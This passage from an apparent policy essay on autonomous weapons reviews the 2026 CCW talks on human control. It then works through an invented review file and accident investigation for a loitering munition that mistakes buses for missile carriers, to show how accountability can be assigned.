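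The rule on modifications is good because it depends on what the weapon does, so retraining would require a review if it significantly changed which vehicles the munition attacked. The wording on training also supports the fourth of the five checks, since knowledge has to reach the users. But "the responsible chain of command" could mean dozens of people, and a state could train all of them without making any one of them accountable for the weapon.

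These steps were also only recommendations. Some participants objected that they should be obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots made the same demand in *Box IV* (2026), asking states to delete a phrase that presented the steps as additions to their legal obligations. A companion statement, *Box V* (2026), welcomed the draft's principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That principle is right, but it doesn't help decide whether the reviewer or the commander is responsible.

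The group produced another version in June, so the December wording isn't final. In August the ICRC argued that the existing elements had to stay. It also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The decision was by consensus, but the members didn't all agree on what they had adopted. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to human control and judgement created no new legal standards.

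More than 70 states wanted to use the group's work as a basis for negotiations. The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last night, the text no longer promised a treaty, but it still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three the text contained neither. The talks were closed, so accounts of who objected to what depend partly on delegates' word.

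On 21 November the CCW conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and any of them can block a decision that requires consensus. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to get a binding rule on human control from the CCW soon, but the decision doesn't prevent governments from improving their own review files now.

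### What a better file would look like

In this invented example, an army wants to buy a new loitering munition with software that recognises military vehicles. The munition never attacked the wrong vehicle in 300 trials in the desert and 30 in towns. Its failure rate could still be as high as just under 1 per cent in the desert and about 9.5 per cent in towns. The testers also ran the software on recorded film of civilian traffic, which revealed a weakness that the live trials had missed.

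| Entry | What it contains | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of understanding | Major Brandt, who led the trials, explains the results to users and must brief a successor before leaving the post | Brandt |
| Version | Recogniser 2.0, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software | The company's chief engineer |
| Tested conditions | 300 clean trials in desert and 30 in towns, all in daylight and dry weather | Brandt |
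| Known failures | On film, the software took 6 of 200 buses for missile carriers; all six had luggage on the roof | Brandt |
| Limits for users | Daylight and dry weather only; in towns, only streets closed to civilian traffic, with an observer watching | Ms Hale, the legal reviewer |
| Acknowledgement | The commander's own description of how the munition fails, and a statement that she answers for where and when she launches it | Captain Imrie |
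| Trigger for review | New software, a new sensor, a new setting or an attack on a civilian vehicle; no new version reaches units until Brandt has tested it and Hale has reviewed the results | Colonel Duarte, who releases software to units |

The acknowledgement is the easiest entry to turn into a formality, so Captain Imrie has to watch the film of the six buses and then write down, without help, when she would refuse to launch. If she doesn't mention buses, Brandt explains the problem again.

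Each of the others also signs a sentence about what they answer for: Brandt for accurate and complete test results, Hale for the limits, and Duarte for the version that units receive. This avoids the split between programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. Imrie knows about the buses and knows that people will hold her responsible for a launch, so she can meet both parts of the condition.

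Most of these entries take little work. Brandt and Hale could probably write theirs in a few days, because most of the effort goes into the trials, which a careful army would want to hold anyway. Frequent software changes add to the work.

Three months later the enemy starts hiding its launchers under nets, and the company delivers version 2.1, which can recognise the hidden launchers. The Lieber Institute points out that American policy already requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under the trigger in this file, which was set in advance, any new software counts as a modification.

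Repeating all 330 trials might take weeks, and soldiers are dying under fire from the hidden launchers. As a compromise, the file allows Brandt to run the film through the new version overnight and hold some fresh trials in the desert over the next few days. If the results are good, Hale can approve version 2.1 for the desert alone, with limits that reflect the smaller number of trials, while units in towns keep version 2.0. But at 11.40 pm Colonel Duarte releases version 2.1 to every unit and writes in the file, "Urgent. Tests to follow."

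### Tracing a strike on a bus

Two days later, in daylight and dry weather, Captain Imrie launches a munition over a town street that the authorities have closed to traffic. A bus with suitcases on its roof, collecting people who had missed an earlier evacuation, turns into the street. The munition dives before the observer can warn the operator, and eleven passengers die.

The investigators start with the launch record, which shows the munition was running version 2.1. The approval covers only version 2.0, so they need to find out whether Imrie knew about the change. She didn't, because the update had installed automatically overnight and her screen didn't display the version number. She had also kept to the limits she had signed for. Somebody should have made the screen show the version, but on this evidence Imrie doesn't deserve the blame.

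Brandt has no results for version 2.1 because nobody gave him time to test it, and Hale never received it for review. The release entry has Duarte's name on it.

Duarte couldn't have known how version 2.1 would behave, but he knew that nobody had tested it, and he had read that the previous version mistook some buses for missile carriers. He had also signed a statement that he answered for the version in use. He is in much the same position as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's commander, who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon. The investigators should count the urgency in his favour, but it doesn't excuse him, because he could have waited for the film test and sent the new version only to units in the desert.

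Before blaming him for the deaths, though, the investigators should find out whether the update made a difference. The munition transmitted its last pictures before impact, so they can run these through both versions. If only version 2.1 selects the bus, Duarte's decision probably led to the deaths. If version 2.0 selects it as well, he still broke the rule, but the strike would probably have happened without his decision. The investigators then have to ask why the army approved the munition for towns.

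That leads to Hale, who knew that there had been only 30 trials in towns and that the software had trouble with buses. She relied on closed streets to keep buses away, so she would have to explain why she expected a street to stay closed during a war. Her decision was reasonable if the town had kept its closures reliably for months, but careless if she had never asked about them.

Small changes to the story would shift responsibility to other people. If headquarters had told Imrie that an evacuation bus was still on its way, she would be to blame for launching. If a general had ordered the release over Duarte's written objection, the general would be responsible for it. But if the release entry were blank, the investigators would still begin with Duarte, because only he had the authority to send software to units.

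People would be tempted to change a file like this after an accident, so the army should send a dated copy of every entry to an office outside the chain of command, such as a military inspector's, on the day somebody signs it. Then Duarte could not add a reassuring test result to the file the morning after the strike, and nobody could quietly remove the six buses from it to protect Hale.

The strike also triggers a review under the file's terms. Units have to stop using version 2.1 until Brandt has tested it and Hale has looked at the results. Hale also has to reconsider the limits for version 2.0. If the army had an incident repository like the one in the US Senate's draft, reviewers of other munitions with similar software could read about the suitcases before approving those munitions.
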